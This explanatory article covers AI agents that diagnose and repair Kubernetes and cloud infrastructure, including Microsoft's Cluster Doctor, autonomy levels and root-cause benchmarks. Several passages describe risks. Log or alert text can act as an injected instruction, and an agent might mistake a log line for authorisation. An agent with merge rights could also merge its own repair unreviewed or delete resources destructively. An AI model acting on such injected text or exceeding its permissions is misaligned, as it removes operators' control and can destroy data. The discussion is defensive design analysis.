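# Agentic Platform Engineering: AI Agents That Operate and Optimise Cloud Infrastructure for AI

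## Platform engineering and what AI agents add to it

Platform engineering is the work of building and running the shared, self-service tools that an organisation's developers use to deploy and operate their software. The *Glossary* of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an open-source body that hosts much of the software in this field, describes it as the design, construction, operation and evolution of a platform. Agentic platform engineering hands part of that work to AI agents. An agent here is a language model running in a loop, where it reads the result of its last query or action and chooses the next one. Some agents only inspect the infrastructure and report on it, while others change it.

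For example, a retailer's software team might want to run eight copies of an assistant that answers customers' questions. The assistant is an application built around a language model, and each running copy needs a GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI.

### The platform under the assistant

On its own, the team would have to set up a deployment pipeline, networking, security, monitoring and compliance before the first customer could ask a question. According to CNCF, internal developer platforms emerged because companies moved to large numbers of small, separately deployed services and could no longer realistically expect every development team to master all of this. The team uses the platform's portal, command-line tool or template to specify what it wants (this model, eight copies, one GPU each), and the platform's tooling supplies the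 rest. Engineers call a supported, ready-made route like this a golden path. Critics object that platforms are expensive to build and maintain, and that a standard route suits some teams badly.

Many internal platforms are built on Kubernetes, open-source software that runs containers (applications packaged with the files they need) on a group of machines and keeps them in a declared state. The group is called a cluster, and each machine is a node. The smallest unit Kubernetes starts or stops is a pod, which holds one or more containers. Once the team has declared that eight pods should run, a program called a control loop repeatedly compares the actual state with the declared one and acts to close any gap. A thermostat is the textbook example, and Kubernetes' *Controllers* opens with it. Kubernetes calls these loops controllers, and each manages one narrow aspect of the cluster. The controller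 for one-off jobs, for example, sends requests to the cluster's central interface, the API server, to create or remove pods, and other components carry out the work. The designers chose many simple controllers over one large program, partly because controllers can fail.

Suppose a machine fails while running two of the assistant's eight copies. A controller finds six pods where there should be eight and requests two more. The scheduler, which assigns pods to nodes, finds no free GPUs, so the new pods wait. Every loop has worked as designed, but the service is still two copies short. A training job may have taken the GPUs, a driver may have crashed, or somebody may have forgotten to shut down an experiment. These loops don't diagnose the cause, and until recently an engineer had to do it.

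The machines, networks and disks come from infrastructure as code, a set of files that describe what should exist. A tool such as Terraform reads the files and creates, changes or deletes resources to match. In Microsoft's *Platform Engineering for the Agentic AI era* (2026), Arnaud Lheureux and David Wright write that the files provide a predictable desired state, a history of changes, plans that people can review before anything happens, and a way to correct drift, meaning differences between the live system and its description. They expect security policies and architecture documents to replace the files one day as the authoritative record, with agents generating the files on demand, but say that for now agents work through infrastructure as code. The change they expect would be difficult because a language model can turn the same policy document into different networks on different days,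 and much of the files' value is that a tool reads them the same way every time.

GitOps adds a rule about where the desired state is stored. OpenGitOps, a standards project whose founding members include Amazon, GitHub and Red Hat, sets four principles. People write the desired state declaratively; they keep it in a store that preserves every version; software pulls it from that store automatically; and software continuously compares it with the running system and tries to apply it. OpenGitOps assigns the last two tasks to "software agents", but these are ordinary reconciling programs without a language model. To go from eight copies to ten, the team edits a number and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review. When the colleague accepts it, a program such as Argo CD applies it to the cluster. An AI agent can also propose changes through pull requests. If it repairs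 only the live cluster, the reconciling program may undo the repair by restoring the state recorded in the repository.

Telemetry is the only outside source of information about the assistant. Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as response time or GPU memory in use. Logs are the messages a program writes, traces follow one request through all the services it touches, and events record what the cluster did, for example that it could not place a pod. Kubernetes produces its events automatically, but the application's own metrics, logs and traces exist only if developers build them into the code, as OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* explains. CNCF also points out that telemetry describes what happened but rarely why. Someone investigating a failed deployment also needs to know who owns it, what changed recently and what fixed the last similar failure.

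Role-based access control determines who may do what. A Kubernetes role is a list of permissions that an administrator attaches to a person or a program. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that roles can only add permissions and that there are no rules that deny them. An administrator therefore cannot give an agent a broad role and then block the dangerous actions within it. The role has to start narrow, following the principle of least privilege, which is to grant only what a task needs. The assistant's role, for example, could let it read pods and events in the team's own partition of the cluster but change nothing.

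### What AI models demand of a cluster

GPUs are expensive and often scarce, whereas the processors that run a conventional web service are fairly cheap and easy to get. Kubernetes allocates whole GPUs by default, so a pod either gets one or waits. If somebody leaves an experiment running overnight, it takes GPU capacity from somebody else.

A failure also loses far more work in training than on a web server, where a restart loses almost nothing. A large training run spreads one model over hundreds or thousands of GPUs that exchange results at every step, so one failed chip usually stops them all. The run then resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. If a run on 1,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint every hour, a failure halfway between checkpoints loses 500 GPU-hours of work, plus the time the job takes to restart.

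Serving a finished model presents a different problem because the load is hard to predict. One customer types a single line to the assistant and the next pastes in a forty-page contract. Nobody knows beforehand how long the answer will be either, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the work they cause. Kubernetes has an autoscaler that adjusts the number of copies in proportion to a measured load, but a new copy needs a free GPU and must first load its model weights, often many gigabytes, into it. The team can pay for idle copies or accept slow answers when demand surges.

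### Scripts, control loops, AIOps and agents

In the early 2000s, well before large language models, researchers at IBM proposed autonomic computing, in which systems manage themselves according to goals that administrators set. Their design was a loop of four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) that share a store of knowledge. A Kubernetes controller that maintains a set number of pods is a simple example. It counts the pods, compares the count with the desired number, and follows a single fixed plan to correct any difference through the API server. Analysis and planning have always been the hard steps, because somebody has to write the logic for them before a failure happens.

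The two stuck pods show how the kinds of automation differ. A script runs a fixed list of commands, such as deleting the waiting pods, creating them again and sending an email. It can switch to a fallback if a command fails, but only to one its author wrote in advance. According to Microsoft, an agent differs from a Bash script because it examines the failure and works out a different strategy. A control loop responds to what it finds, but only to one kind of gap and with the response its programmers gave it. The controller has created its two replacement pods and has nothing more to request, and the scheduler will keep trying to place them for a week if no GPU comes free.

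AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations) applies statistical models to telemetry. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how the field has developed. Early methods turned telemetry into anomaly scores, predictions or labels. Later methods also used the structure of the system, with graphs of which service calls which and causal models meant to separate the original fault from its downstream symptoms. For the retailer, such a model might flag the assistant's response time as abnormal and rank the GPU nodes as the most likely source, but a person still has to interpret the ranking and decide what to do.

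An agent differs from a fixed pipeline in that its next step depends on what it has found so far. Zhao and colleagues treat this, rather than fluent English, as the defining property. They count a system as agentic if it has at least two of these: an explicit operational goal, hypotheses or other investigation state that persist between steps, repeated selection of what to observe or which tool to use, and a decision to stop, escalate or act based on new evidence. Adding more models isn't enough by itself, so a panel of language models that votes on a fixed set of evidence is still a fixed pipeline.

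The older tools are still useful. Zhao and colleagues still prefer specialised models for scoring telemetry at high frequency, because language models have shown mixed gains and high costs when used directly for detection. Language models are more useful for interpreting an alert or connecting it with a recent change. If the steps of a task are known and never vary, a script is cheaper and easier to trust.

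### From an alert to the next query

An alert arrives at 14:10 because the assistant's slowest answers are taking nine seconds. The team's target, called a service-level objective, is four seconds.

The agent first identifies the service, version and time interval the alert refers to, and the baseline for comparison. Zhao and colleagues call this grounding. Then it lists competing explanations. More customers may be writing, the version released at 13:30 may be slower, or some copies of the service may be missing. Next, it looks for the query that would best distinguish between these explanations. Counting the running copies is a good candidate because it takes little effort and directly tests whether any are missing. To run the query, the agent calls a tool with defined inputs, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that connects agents to external tools and data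 sources. A program between the agent and the cluster can check the call against the agent's permissions before it goes through.

The result shows six copies running and two waiting since 13:52, when response times also began to rise. The agent now ranks the missing copies as the most likely cause and moves the 13:30 release lower on its list. It then queries the events attached to the two waiting pods, and the cycle begins again.

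Zhao and colleagues put the agent's choice into a formula. With words in place of their symbols, it reads

$$\text{decision} \sim \pi(\text{causes},\ \text{observations},\ \text{dependencies},\ \text{knowledge},\ \text{tools},\ \text{permissions})$$

The agent's decision rule $\pi$ chooses a query, a test, an action, a hand-over to a person or a stop. It uses six inputs: the current candidate causes, everything observed so far, the map of which components depend on which, operational knowledge such as written procedures and past incidents, the catalogue of tools, and the rules and permissions. Any action it chooses must be one the agent may take without a new human decision, and the set of such actions does not grow when further evidence makes the agent surer of its diagnosis.

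The cycle can go wrong in several places. With weak grounding, an agent compares numbers from different hours or different versions. If it settles too early on the 13:30 release as the cause, it uses every later query to look for confirmation. If nobody took a measurement that the agent needs, it cannot recover that measurement by reasoning, and it should report that the evidence does not separate the remaining explanations. Attackers can also reach the agent through logs, because text that a customer types into the assistant can end up in a log and read like an instruction. Zhao and colleagues therefore want agents to treat telemetry as untrusted input.

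Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain on which an operator could have acted. In their example, a new release of a payment service keeps objects in a cache without limit. Memory fills up, the program stalls while it clears space, and payments slow down. The checkout then retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further. Restarting a pod may help for a while and is a mitigation, an action that restores service whether or not it removes the cause. A rollback to the earlier release removes the cause, but recovery is complete only when response times and the queues of waiting work are back at an acceptable level.

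### The term and its boundaries

Microsoft's *Agentic Platform Engineering with GitHub Copilot* (2026) defines the practice as "giving the platform the ability to observe, reason, and act", with people still in control. Its main example, Cluster Doctor, investigates failed deployments and proposes a repair for a person to approve. Other practitioners define the term more broadly, to cover goal-driven agents that use infrastructure state, policies and telemetry to make decisions within limits on matters such as security and cost. The agents carry out changes themselves, and each change is recorded and can be reversed. These practitioners treat human approval of every action as an early stage, after which agents earn permission to act alone on a limited set of tasks.

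The phrase "agentic platform engineering" can describe a system that opens pull requests or one that deletes servers, and Microsoft has published both. Its *Putting Agentic Platform Engineering to the test* (2026) demonstrates Git-ape, which deploys resources on the Azure cloud from a chat window and removes them on the command "destroy". Git-ape's sample settings turn off the read-only option.

It is unclear who coined the term "agentic platform engineering". Cisco's Outshift unit dates its own work on the idea to April 2024, which led to JARVIS, a system of more than 15 sub-agents and over 40 tool-calling agents. Developers could ask it in plain language to deploy a container on a test cluster. Outshift had released it as open source by June 2025. *Unlocking 10x Productivity* (Aradhyula, Kalpage and colleagues, 2025) describes the same line of work, and its authors have job titles such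 as "AI Agentic Platform Engineer". The tenfold gain in the title is Cisco's own claim. Microsoft had meanwhile introduced a related term in *Agentic DevOps* (2025). In DevOps, one team owns software from development to production, and platform engineering gives many such teams a common set of tools.

Building platforms for other agents to run on is separate from using agents to do platform engineering, though the two often share a label. If the retailer's assistant can look up orders and issue refunds, it is itself an agent, and giving it an identity, permissions and a safe place to run is platform engineering for agents. An agent that finds out why two copies of the assistant are missing is doing platform engineering. The blogger dgallitelli distinguishes agents "on" a platform from agents "in" it, and observes that the first go wrong when they cannot see the organisation's context, while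 the second crash in production. CNCF would like one platform to serve both purposes. Its example is OpenChoreo, an early-stage project that it hosts. People use OpenChoreo through a portal, and agents use it through MCP servers.

### What a wrong action costs

The work that agents might take over runs from creating machines to trimming the bill, and mistakes in it are far from equal. For the retailer's assistant they look roughly like this:

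| Operation | What an agent might do | What a wrong action costs |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | Create or delete GPU machines, disks and networks | Deleting the wrong disk destroys customer data for good unless a separate backup exists; surplus machines run up a bill |
| Deployment | Roll out a new version of the model | Every customer gets slow or wrong answers until someone rolls it back |
| Policy checks | Compare a proposed change with the security rules | A missed violation opens a hole in production; false alarms block sound work and teach people to go round the check |
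| Diagnosis | Query telemetry and name a cause | Lost time, and a harmful repair if somebody acts on the answer |
| Repair | Restart a pod, move it or roll back a release | The outage spreads, or the restart wipes the evidence; a training job loses its work since the last checkpoint |
| Scaling | Change the number of copies | With too few, requests time out; with too many, other teams lose their GPUs |
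| Cost | Shut down machines that look idle | The "idle" machine was the standby for an emergency, or held an experiment somebody had paused |

Diagnosis is a natural place to start using AI agents because it does no damage on its own. It stays safe only as long as a person or an independent check reviews the diagnosis before any repair. Provisioning is much riskier because an agent can delete a disk with a single call, and no later call can restore the data.

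### How much an agent may do alone

Zhao and colleagues grade systems on a five-level scale of authority, which they define as the strongest thing a system does without a new human decision. The examples come from their survey, except at L3, where none of the 22 systems they audited falls.

| Level | What the system does | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Scores, classifies or ranks the data it receives | Interpret the result and act on it | DeepLog, which detects departures from the normal order of log messages |
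| L1, copilot | Retrieves, summarises, explains and recommends | Select the evidence and carry out every action | RCACopilot, which gathers diagnostic data by a preset procedure, after which a language model names the category of cause |
| L2, read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries, one after another | Approve the conclusions and make all changes | RCAgent, which investigates faults with platform tools at Alibaba Cloud |
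| L3, supervised operator | Prepares or carries out a bounded action that a person has explicitly approved | Authorise each action | A tool that previews the rollback of the assistant's release, waits for an engineer's approval and then runs it |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Detects, investigates and carries out pre-approved, reversible actions | Set the limits and review exceptions | Nissist, which carries out the troubleshooting steps its engine supports and passes the rest to on-call engineers |

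The level depends on what the agent is permitted to do, not on how capable its model is. An agent that diagnoses problems extremely well but has read-only access stays at L2. A simple program with no general ability to diagnose can have more authority if it is allowed to run one pre-approved recovery action. The same agent may therefore be at L4 on a test cluster and L2 in production, only because its administrator gave it a different role in each.

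Higher levels need stronger safeguards around the system. At L2, Zhao and colleagues ask for restricted read tools, budgets, an audit record and a rule for when to stop. At L3, they ask for checks before the action, a preview, an approval and a rollback. At L4, they ask for a fixed set of allowed actions, canaries (changes tried first on a small part of the system), checks that the service has recovered, and a kill switch.

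L4 actions must be reversible, which is harder to achieve on an AI cluster than on most others. An agent can roll the assistant back to yesterday's release and restore today's if the rollback was a mistake. But if it restarts a training job by mistake, the job loses the hours of work done since its last checkpoint, even though it gets its GPUs back.

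## Cluster Doctor: an agent that investigates failed deployments and proposes repairs

Microsoft published the design of Cluster Doctor in March 2026, along with a repository that anyone can copy and a simulated failure to practise on. It contains very little new software. Argo CD reports the failure, and GitHub's automated jobs connect Argo CD to GitHub Copilot, a general coding assistant that does the reasoning.

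The parts are ordinary, so it is easy to follow a failure through the system and see where a person can stop it. Microsoft gives no figures on how often the agent finds the right cause, which controlled tests would have to measure.

### Three stages of the design

Microsoft divides the design into three "acts". The first deals with knowledge that only a few experienced engineers have. Copilot reads the organisation's code, infrastructure files and conventions, so developers can ask it what they would otherwise have asked those engineers. A new developer at the retailer could ask how the deployment pipeline works, or have Copilot assemble a database from Terraform modules that the platform team has vetted. Copilot can also catalogue resources that somebody created by hand in Azure's web portal and write the missing infrastructure files for them.

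In the second act, Copilot checks code against the organisation's standards. Every push (an upload of changes to the repository) starts an automated job that runs Copilot with a fixed prompt to check whether the documentation needs an update, the new code has tests and the infrastructure files comply with the security policy. The rules are in a plain text file, so adding a compliance requirement takes one line of text and no new code. Microsoft counts this as an advantage over fixed checks, and for vague rules it probably is. But a language model's judgements can vary here too, and anyone who can edit the rules file can loosen the rules. For a rule with no exceptions, such as a ban on customer databases accepting connections from the open internet, a conventional policy check is safer.

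The third act is Cluster Doctor, which Microsoft suggests building gradually. Experienced engineers first write down the commands they would run on an unhealthy cluster, and in what order. The team then connects the agent to its alerts, but a person still starts each investigation. The agent starts investigations automatically only at a later stage.

### From the failure to the pull request

Suppose the retailer's team releases a new version of a small order-lookup service at two in the afternoon. The assistant calls this service whenever a customer asks about a parcel. The deployment file limits each container to 256 MiB of memory. At nine the next morning, as customers start writing, containers reach the limit. The Linux kernel kills them, Kubernetes restarts them, and some lookups fail.

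When Argo CD finds that a deployment is unhealthy, its notification component creates a message with the name of the application, the cluster, the Azure resource group, the region and the reason for the failure. Argo CD then sends the message to GitHub as an event. The team chooses what the message includes and can add links or suggested commands.

The event starts a workflow that opens an issue, which is an entry in the repository's list of problems. If the application already has an issue, the workflow adds a comment to it instead. An engineer reads the issue, decides that it deserves an investigation and attaches the label "cluster-doctor".

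Attaching the label starts another workflow on a temporary machine. The workflow copies the repository, installs Copilot's command-line tool and signs in to Azure through workload identity federation. GitHub issues a short-lived signed token that identifies the workflow. Azure checks the token against a trust relationship that an administrator has set up and returns a temporary credential, so the team has no permanent Azure password to store or lose. The team still needs a personal access token, which can last for months, for some actions on the GitHub repository.

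The agent then works through five steps from its instructions file: collect, verify, diagnose, triage and remediate. It runs kubectl, the standard Kubernetes command-line tool, and finds the containers that were killed for running out of memory, which Kubernetes labels "OOMKilled". It can get more detailed telemetry from an MCP server inside the cluster. For harder problems, such as unexplained network delays, it can use Inspektor Gadget, a set of tools based on eBPF, which lets small programs observe a machine from within the Linux kernel.

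In the memory case, the agent opens a pull request that raises the limit from 256 to 512 MiB and summarises the cause. An engineer reads the pull request and accepts or rejects it. If she accepts it, Argo CD applies the new limit to the cluster.

People decide whether to investigate a failure and whether to accept the repair. In the last stage of Microsoft's plan, a workflow attaches the label automatically, so only the second decision remains. The engineer finds a pull request waiting when she first looks at the failure, which could save a good deal of time at night. But nobody reads the issue before the agent does, so the agent could act on misleading or malicious text in the Argo CD message before anyone has seen it. The engineer also sees the agent's confident explanation along with the failure, and may find it harder to think of another.

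Automatic labels could also create unnecessary work. The workflow recognises duplicates by application, so a faulty machine that breaks twelve applications would produce twelve issues. Each issue would start an agent, which might propose a repair for its application even though the fault is in the machine. An engineer who saw twelve issues arrive within a minute would probably look for a shared cause before labelling any of them.

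### A low limit or a memory leak

Raising the limit to 512 MiB is the right repair if the order-lookup service is healthy and needs 310 MiB when it is busy, because the old limit was then too low. But the new version may have a memory leak, meaning that it holds on to memory it no longer needs. In that case its memory use will climb to whatever limit the team sets, and raising the limit only delays the next failure. Kubernetes records "OOMKilled" in both cases.

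Some arithmetic shows what a leak would do. If a container starts with $b$ MiB in use, leaks $r$ MiB an hour and has a limit of $L$ MiB, it survives for

$$t = \frac{L - b}{r}$$

hours. With 180 MiB at the start and a leak of 4 MiB an hour, that is 19 hours under the old limit, which fits a release at two in the afternoon and a crash at nine the next morning. Under the new limit it is 83 hours. If the engineer accepted the change on a Friday afternoon, the service would run well all weekend and fail again early on Tuesday.

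To tell the cases apart, she needs the graph of memory use since the release. If memory use stayed flat overnight and jumped when customers arrived, the limit is probably too low. A steady climb through the quiet hours suggests a leak. But some leaks grow only when the service handles requests, so memory use is also flat at night. To detect those, she has to compare the peaks from several busy periods. A leaking service peaks higher each time, while a healthy one peaks at about the same level, even if it doesn't free all the memory afterwards. The old limit hides some of this evidence because the kernel kills the container before anyone can see where its memory use would have levelled off.

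She can also check the previous version's memory use. If it ran for weeks at 170 MiB under the same traffic, something in the new release has changed, and she should read that code before paying for more memory. She can give one copy the higher limit and watch it for a few days. She can also check earlier comments on the same issue, because a service that keeps failing every few days after its limit is raised is very likely leaking memory.

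She should also check how the change affects the rest of the cluster. Kubernetes places pods according to their memory request, which is set separately from their memory limit. If the pull request raises both by 256 MiB for twenty copies, the service reserves another 5 GiB. If it raises only the limit, the copies may together use more memory than the machines have, and the kernel may start killing other teams' containers.

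If she finds a leak, she doesn't have to reject the pull request. More memory would keep the service running for customers for three days while somebody fixes the code, and rolling back to the previous version might work even better. But it would be a mistake to close the issue as if either step had fixed the leak.

A reviewer has almost no basis for judging a one-line change from 256 to 512. Nadav Erell, who runs the Kubernetes tools company Skyhook, argues in KubeFM's *The Missing Interface for Kubernetes AI Agents* that a useful pull request from an agent should also contain the rendered output (the final configuration the cluster will receive) and a bundle of evidence. For the order-lookup service, that evidence would have to include the memory graph and the comparison with the previous release. Otherwise the engineer has to gather them herself, which is much of the work the agent was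 supposed to save her.

Teja Kusireddy made a similar point in a comment on Microsoft's post. He doubted that automation was the hard part. In his experience, many of these systems stall because engineers don't feel comfortable approving an agent's pull request without redoing the work.

Some survey evidence supports this. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, asked 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries about their use of agents. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026), 62% frequently rely on agents to work out why a system broke, and more than half cannot measure whether the agents are right. The time engineers spend checking an agent's reasoning is now called the verification tax. Most respondents said agents help them spot problems sooner, but 14% said recovery had become slower since agents were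 introduced. These are opinions, and Splunk has an interest in selling tools that monitor agents. Even so, slower recovery is to be expected wherever checking an agent's diagnosis takes longer than diagnosing the failure used to.

### Instructions and permissions

Cluster Doctor's safety rules are in the same text file as its diagnostic steps. The agent must never attempt a destructive change without authorisation, and it must verify which cluster it is connected to before it writes anything. A language model will usually follow these sensible instructions, but it reads them as text alongside the issue and the logs. It may misjudge what counts as destructive, or mistake a line in a log for authorisation. If its credentials allow it to delete a deployment, nothing in the file can prevent the deletion.

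That has to come from the cluster. Cluster Doctor needs very few permissions, because Argo CD applies the repair after a person has accepted it. For the memory case, the agent needs to read pods, events, logs, deployments and metrics. Its role can omit permission to create, change or delete anything, to open a command line inside a container, or to read stored passwords. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, gives its own operations agent somewhat broader access. *How we build an autonomous SRE Agent for Kubernetes Deployments* describes read access to the whole cluster and tightly limited write access, both enforced through the cluster's own access control.

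An administrator has to check more than one set of credentials, because the agent reaches the cluster both through kubectl, with the identity it obtained from Azure, and through the MCP server. In Microsoft's *Troubleshooting AKS Clusters with AI Agents and the AKS-MCP Server*, a server that runs inside the cluster has its own Azure identity and Kubernetes service account (an account for a program). A strict role for kubectl achieves little if that service account can change anything in the cluster. Inspektor Gadget poses a different problem, because its programs need high privileges on the machine even if they only observe the kernel.

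The agent's access to GitHub needs limits as well. If its access token can merge pull requests, the agent could in principle merge its own repair without review, so the repository should require approval from a person. That person has to read the whole change, because some teams also describe databases and other Azure resources in the repository that Argo CD applies. Depending on the settings, merging a pull request that removes one of those descriptions deletes the resource itself, even though the agent's role in the cluster is read-only.

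### What other agents do without asking

A year earlier, Microsoft's *CLI Agent for AKS* (2025) introduced a command-line assistant for its Kubernetes service that leaves decisions to the operator. The team eventually wanted to build a self-healing system, but began with human approval because agents can misread telemetry or act on incomplete data, and production failures are expensive. Other companies require approval at different points, and some let customers remove that step.

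Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's commercial product for this work, named after site reliability engineers, who keep services running. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes its two main settings. In Review, the agent investigates and proposes an action, such as restarting an application, which a person approves or denies. In Autonomous, it takes the action and reports afterwards. Incident response defaults to Review and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous, but a global setting caps both. That setting also defaults to Review, so a new customer's agent shouldn't act alone until an administrator raises the cap. However, Microsoft also says that most teams leave the global setting at Review and switch a few trusted triggers to Autonomous, which the cap as described would prevent. A team that depends on the cap would do well to test it first.

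The setting and the agent's permissions are separate, and both must allow an action. In Autonomous mode, an agent with read-only permissions cannot restart the application on its own. According to Microsoft, it asks an administrator to authorise the operation with their own credentials, does not keep those credentials, and returns to its usual identity afterwards. Limiting the agent's permissions therefore means that a person must approve any operation outside them, even in Autonomous mode.

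According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, an agent with a broad role can run any operation available through Azure's command-line tool, and may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch a trigger to Autonomous if they consistently approve its proposals. But customers will have approved only individual actions, and an autonomous trigger also lets the agent take actions they have never reviewed. A team that approved twenty restarts, for example, hasn't seen what the agent will do when it decides that a restart isn't enough.

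The risk of an action also depends on when it is taken. Google's *AI in SRE* gives the example of taking a group of machines out of service, which may be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk when regional traffic peaks. Google wants its agents to assess each action against current conditions, and it starts them at levels where a person approves what they do. A switch left on Autonomous from month to month is a much cruder control because it doesn't adjust to those conditions.

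Approval in Azure SRE Agent may not cover every action, either. A later version of Microsoft's *Run modes* applies the approval step to operations on Azure infrastructure and lets other actions proceed according to the customer's response plan. Posting a message to the team's chat without approval is fairly harmless, but calling an outside tool that can change a system would be riskier, so a customer should check whether such calls need approval.

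AWS DevOps Agent, from Amazon's cloud business, focuses on investigation. Greg Eppel, who is responsible for bringing it to market, explains in KubeFM's *AI-Powered Incident Response on Kubernetes* that it builds a graph of how services, pods and other resources depend on one another. It can trace a fault from the running cluster back through the deployment pipeline to the pull request that introduced it. It can start from a ticket in ServiceNow, an incident-tracking system, and keeps the ticket updated. It also reviews the past week's investigations for recurring patterns. For the order-lookup service, the link to the pull request would be particularly useful because it would take the engineer straight to the code that might be leaking.

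New Relic, another monitoring company, has a Kubernetes agent in public preview. The trade publication DQ Channels reports that it runs more than 90 specialised detectors over events, logs and traces, then generates repair code for engineers to review and execute. Elastic's workflow starts as soon as an alert fires, but returns only evidence and recommended next steps. Help Net Security's *Elastic brings AI-driven incident investigation to Kubernetes and observability tools* first says that the root cause will be known by the time an engineer opens the alert, but later says, more believably, that the engineer may sometimes get only a structured starting point.

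The open-source kagent is a framework for building agents, so the authority each agent has depends on how it is built. CNCF's *Solving Cloud Native Operation Challenges with AI Agents* describes tools that fetch logs or call outside services, and tasks that include rolling out new versions and changing access permissions. A team could use kagent to build a read-only agent or one that rewrites the network's security settings. Whoever installs it has to check each agent's tools and cluster role.

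Komodor gives its agent the most freedom in routine cases. Itiel Shwartz, its co-founder and chief technology officer, claims in TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* that the agent can solve "something like 30% of the cases" alone and inform a person afterwards. This is a vendor's estimate of its own product, and he doesn't specify which cases he counted, how many repairs failed or made things worse, or how many problems Kubernetes' own restarts would have fixed. The routine work includes restarts, rollbacks and scaling, so 30% of incidents could be a much smaller share of the hours engineers spend on them. Shwartz adds that Komodor validated its models before letting them act in production, a step he says the industry neglects.

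| System | What it may do before a person decides |
|---|---|
| Cluster Doctor | Investigate and open a pull request, once somebody or a workflow has applied the label |
| AWS DevOps Agent | Investigate, send updates to Slack and keep ServiceNow tickets current |
| Azure SRE Agent | Investigate and propose an action; in Autonomous, also carry out whatever its permissions allow |
| New Relic's Kubernetes agent | Investigate and write code for a repair |
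| Elastic's workflow | Investigate when an alert fires and recommend next steps |
| kagent | Whatever the tools and the cluster role of the particular agent allow |
| Komodor | Repair routine failures and report afterwards, by the company's account |

Beth Adele Long, an incident response specialist at Adaptive Capacity Labs, would limit agents to read-only access during an incident. She told Salter (2026), in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, that write access powerful enough to be useful is probably also dangerous, and that responders already have enough to work out without an agent making a strange change at machine speed. She considered an exception for trivial cases but decided against it. Her argument is weakest for narrow actions that are easy to undo, like restarting one copy out of twenty, and much stronger for an agent that can run any command in Azure's toolset.

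### Buying a product or equipping a coding agent

Cluster Doctor is a general coding agent with a file of instructions and a connection to the cluster. If that is enough, a company may not need a dedicated "AI SRE", the industry's name for a product that investigates incidents. Roy Libman makes this argument in *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context*, published on CNCF's site in October 2026. He claims that most companies already own most of an AI SRE, because coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can investigate a Kubernetes cluster. He says these agents mainly lack context.

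CNCF labels the article a member post, and Libman is chief product officer at Skyhook, the company Erell runs. Skyhook makes Radar, a tool that supplies agents with this kind of context. His evidence is a test of the same agent and model on 50 live faults, with and without read-only information from Radar. *Give Your Agent Context Before You Buy an AI SRE* (Libman, 2026) reports that the agent reached its answer about three times faster with the information and was slightly more accurate. The agent could find most of the same answers without Radar, so the gain was mainly in speed. Because the test compares a coding agent only with itself, it doesn't show whether a dedicated product would have done better.

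ResolveAI, which sells such a product, made that comparison and got the opposite answer. In a November press release, it said its system had solved about twice as many of 178 production alerts as general coding agents had (*ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*, Business News This Week). The result depends heavily on how much information the coding agents had, because an agent with a graph of the services and a history of recent changes is a far stronger competitor than one that starts from raw logs.

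Both companies think general models fail because they don't know the environment they are investigating, though their marketing suggests less agreement. Organisations keep their incidents private and often don't record the causes, so a larger model can't learn them from published data. ResolveAI concludes that a model has to be trained to look for the answer in a running system, while Libman thinks better information is enough.

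An internal test at Snowflake, which owns the monitoring product Observe, gives Libman some support. Claude Code answered 7.8% of 56 questions correctly when it had only raw queries and keyword search. The share rose to 26.2% when Snowflake added interfaces that match a vague name such as "payments" to the right service and locate its data. It reached 69% with further interfaces that directly report a service's health and dependencies. Snowflake chose the questions and built the interfaces, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. But the largest gain came when engineers built their own knowledge of how to read telemetry into the tools, and such knowledge is a good part of what customers buy in a dedicated product.

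More data alone can make an agent worse. Shwartz complains that each time he gives his models more, they stop working properly or start to hallucinate. To avoid this, Komodor divides detection, investigation and repair among separate agents, each of which receives only the data it needs. Some of the missing context isn't in any database. CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026) describes teams with outdated written procedures and a few engineers who keep the rest in their heads. Neither a coding agent nor a bought product can access that knowledge, so Microsoft's plan starts with experienced engineers writing down how they investigate.

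Practitioners have already tried the cheaper approach with other coding agents. *The Claude Code SRE Handbook* describes a small program that turns alerts into draft pull requests, much as Cluster Doctor does. It also describes a case in which Claude Code, given a short file of extra instructions, repaired a timing fault in a live online shop.

Before signing a contract, the retailer could test this itself by recreating twenty of its own past failures on a test cluster, including at least one low memory limit and one memory leak. It would give its existing coding agent and the product on offer the same read-only access. Its engineers know the true causes, so they can count the correct diagnoses and record how long each diagnosis took to produce and to check.

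## How well agents find the cause of a failure

Researchers test agents much as the retailer did with its twenty recreated failures, but on a larger scale. They take a failure whose cause they already know, give an agent telemetry and tools, and compare its answer with the known cause. A benchmark is a shared set of such failures with a fixed way of scoring the answers.

### Injected faults and replayed incidents

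One way to get failures with known causes is fault injection, in which researchers deliberately break a working system. They might fill a disk, slow down a network link or deploy a container image that doesn't exist. Because they choose the fault and when it occurs, they know the right answer and can repeat the test with another agent. RCABench, for example, contains 1,430 cases from Train Ticket, an open-source booking system made of many small services.

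The alternative is to replay a real incident from its records. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes such a test on production incidents from a large IT company. The failures are real, but the recorded cause is what the engineers concluded afterwards, which may be wrong, and the agent can use only measurements taken at the time. Some benchmarks combine the methods by injecting faults, recording the telemetry and giving agents only the recording.

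The simplest score is the share of cases in which the agent names the faulty service. It is easy to compute and compare, but it omits much of what an on-call engineer needs.

### The right service for the wrong reason

When the order-lookup service ran out of memory, an agent that blamed a low memory limit and one that blamed a leak would both get full marks, because both named the order-lookup service. But the engineer needs to know which of the two explanations is right.

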